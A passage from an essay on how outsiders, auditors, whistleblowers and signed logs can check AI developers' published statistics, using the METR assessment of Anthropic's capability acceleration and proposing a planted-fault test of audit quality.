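An employee may be the only person who can explain why a company changed a definition just before a bad quarter. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, but a misleading intervention rate may be neither. The Securities and Exchange Commission offers a stronger incentive by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million, but only for violations of securities law. Employees also can't report errors they haven't noticed, and fewer people will be able to notice them if agents compile the statistics.

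Outsiders can find large discrepancies without anyone's cooperation by comparing a developer's figures with outside data. Anthropic cites evidence that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025. A developer that reported flat coding use over the same period might be undercounting, or it might be losing customers to rivals.

The METR case shows how much outsiders can miss when they rely on public data. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the two years before, but it dated the acceleration to April 2024, long before the change METR examined. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models,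 which outsiders didn't have, made that explanation much less plausible.

| Check | Honest error | Selective definition | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing published figures | Large errors | Only if two definitions clash | Only if the false figures conflict |
| Independent audit | Yes, with a sample to relabel | Yes, if the auditor can question definitions | Some, with records from outside the company |
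| Securities liability | Encourages the company to look | Yes, if it misleads investors | Penalises it after someone finds it |
| Signed logs | No | No | Later changes, but not false or missing entries |
| Whistleblowers | If staff notice | Yes, if staff know the reason | Yes, if someone who knows comes forward |
| Outside data | Large errors | Sometimes | Large discrepancies |

Audits and signed logs work best together. An auditor who arrives in January could use the signatures to check that June's logs haven't changed, and could also look for wrong labels and slanted definitions, which can't be found by checking signatures.

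### Testing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits are. Researchers could test auditors by planting faults in reports and counting how many the auditors find. For example, they could prepare 60 quarterly reports from the logs of companies that agreed to take part. They would leave 30 correct, put classification errors in ten, change a definition without saying so in another ten, and base the last ten on altered logs.

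Two audit organisations would examine all 60 reports separately. For half of the reports, one would get the full logs and the other only summaries and interviews, and they would swap for the rest. If auditors caught nine of the ten falsified reports with full logs but only two with summaries and interviews, a reporting law would have to guarantee access to logs. If they also wrongly flagged ten of the 30 correct reports, regulators shouldn't penalise a company based only on an auditor's finding.

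A smaller test could measure how much the public lost through Anthropic's redactions. One group of researchers would read METR's full evidence under a confidentiality agreement, a second would read only the published assessment with METR's own estimate removed, and both would estimate the acceleration. If both groups estimated about two, the redactions made little difference to readers, but if the second group estimated 1.4, the missing evidence mattered a great deal. If the researchers with full access disagreed with METR, the public would know that it had been relying on one team's reading of ambiguous data. Anthropic could run this test soon, since the evidence exists and the company already plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations.
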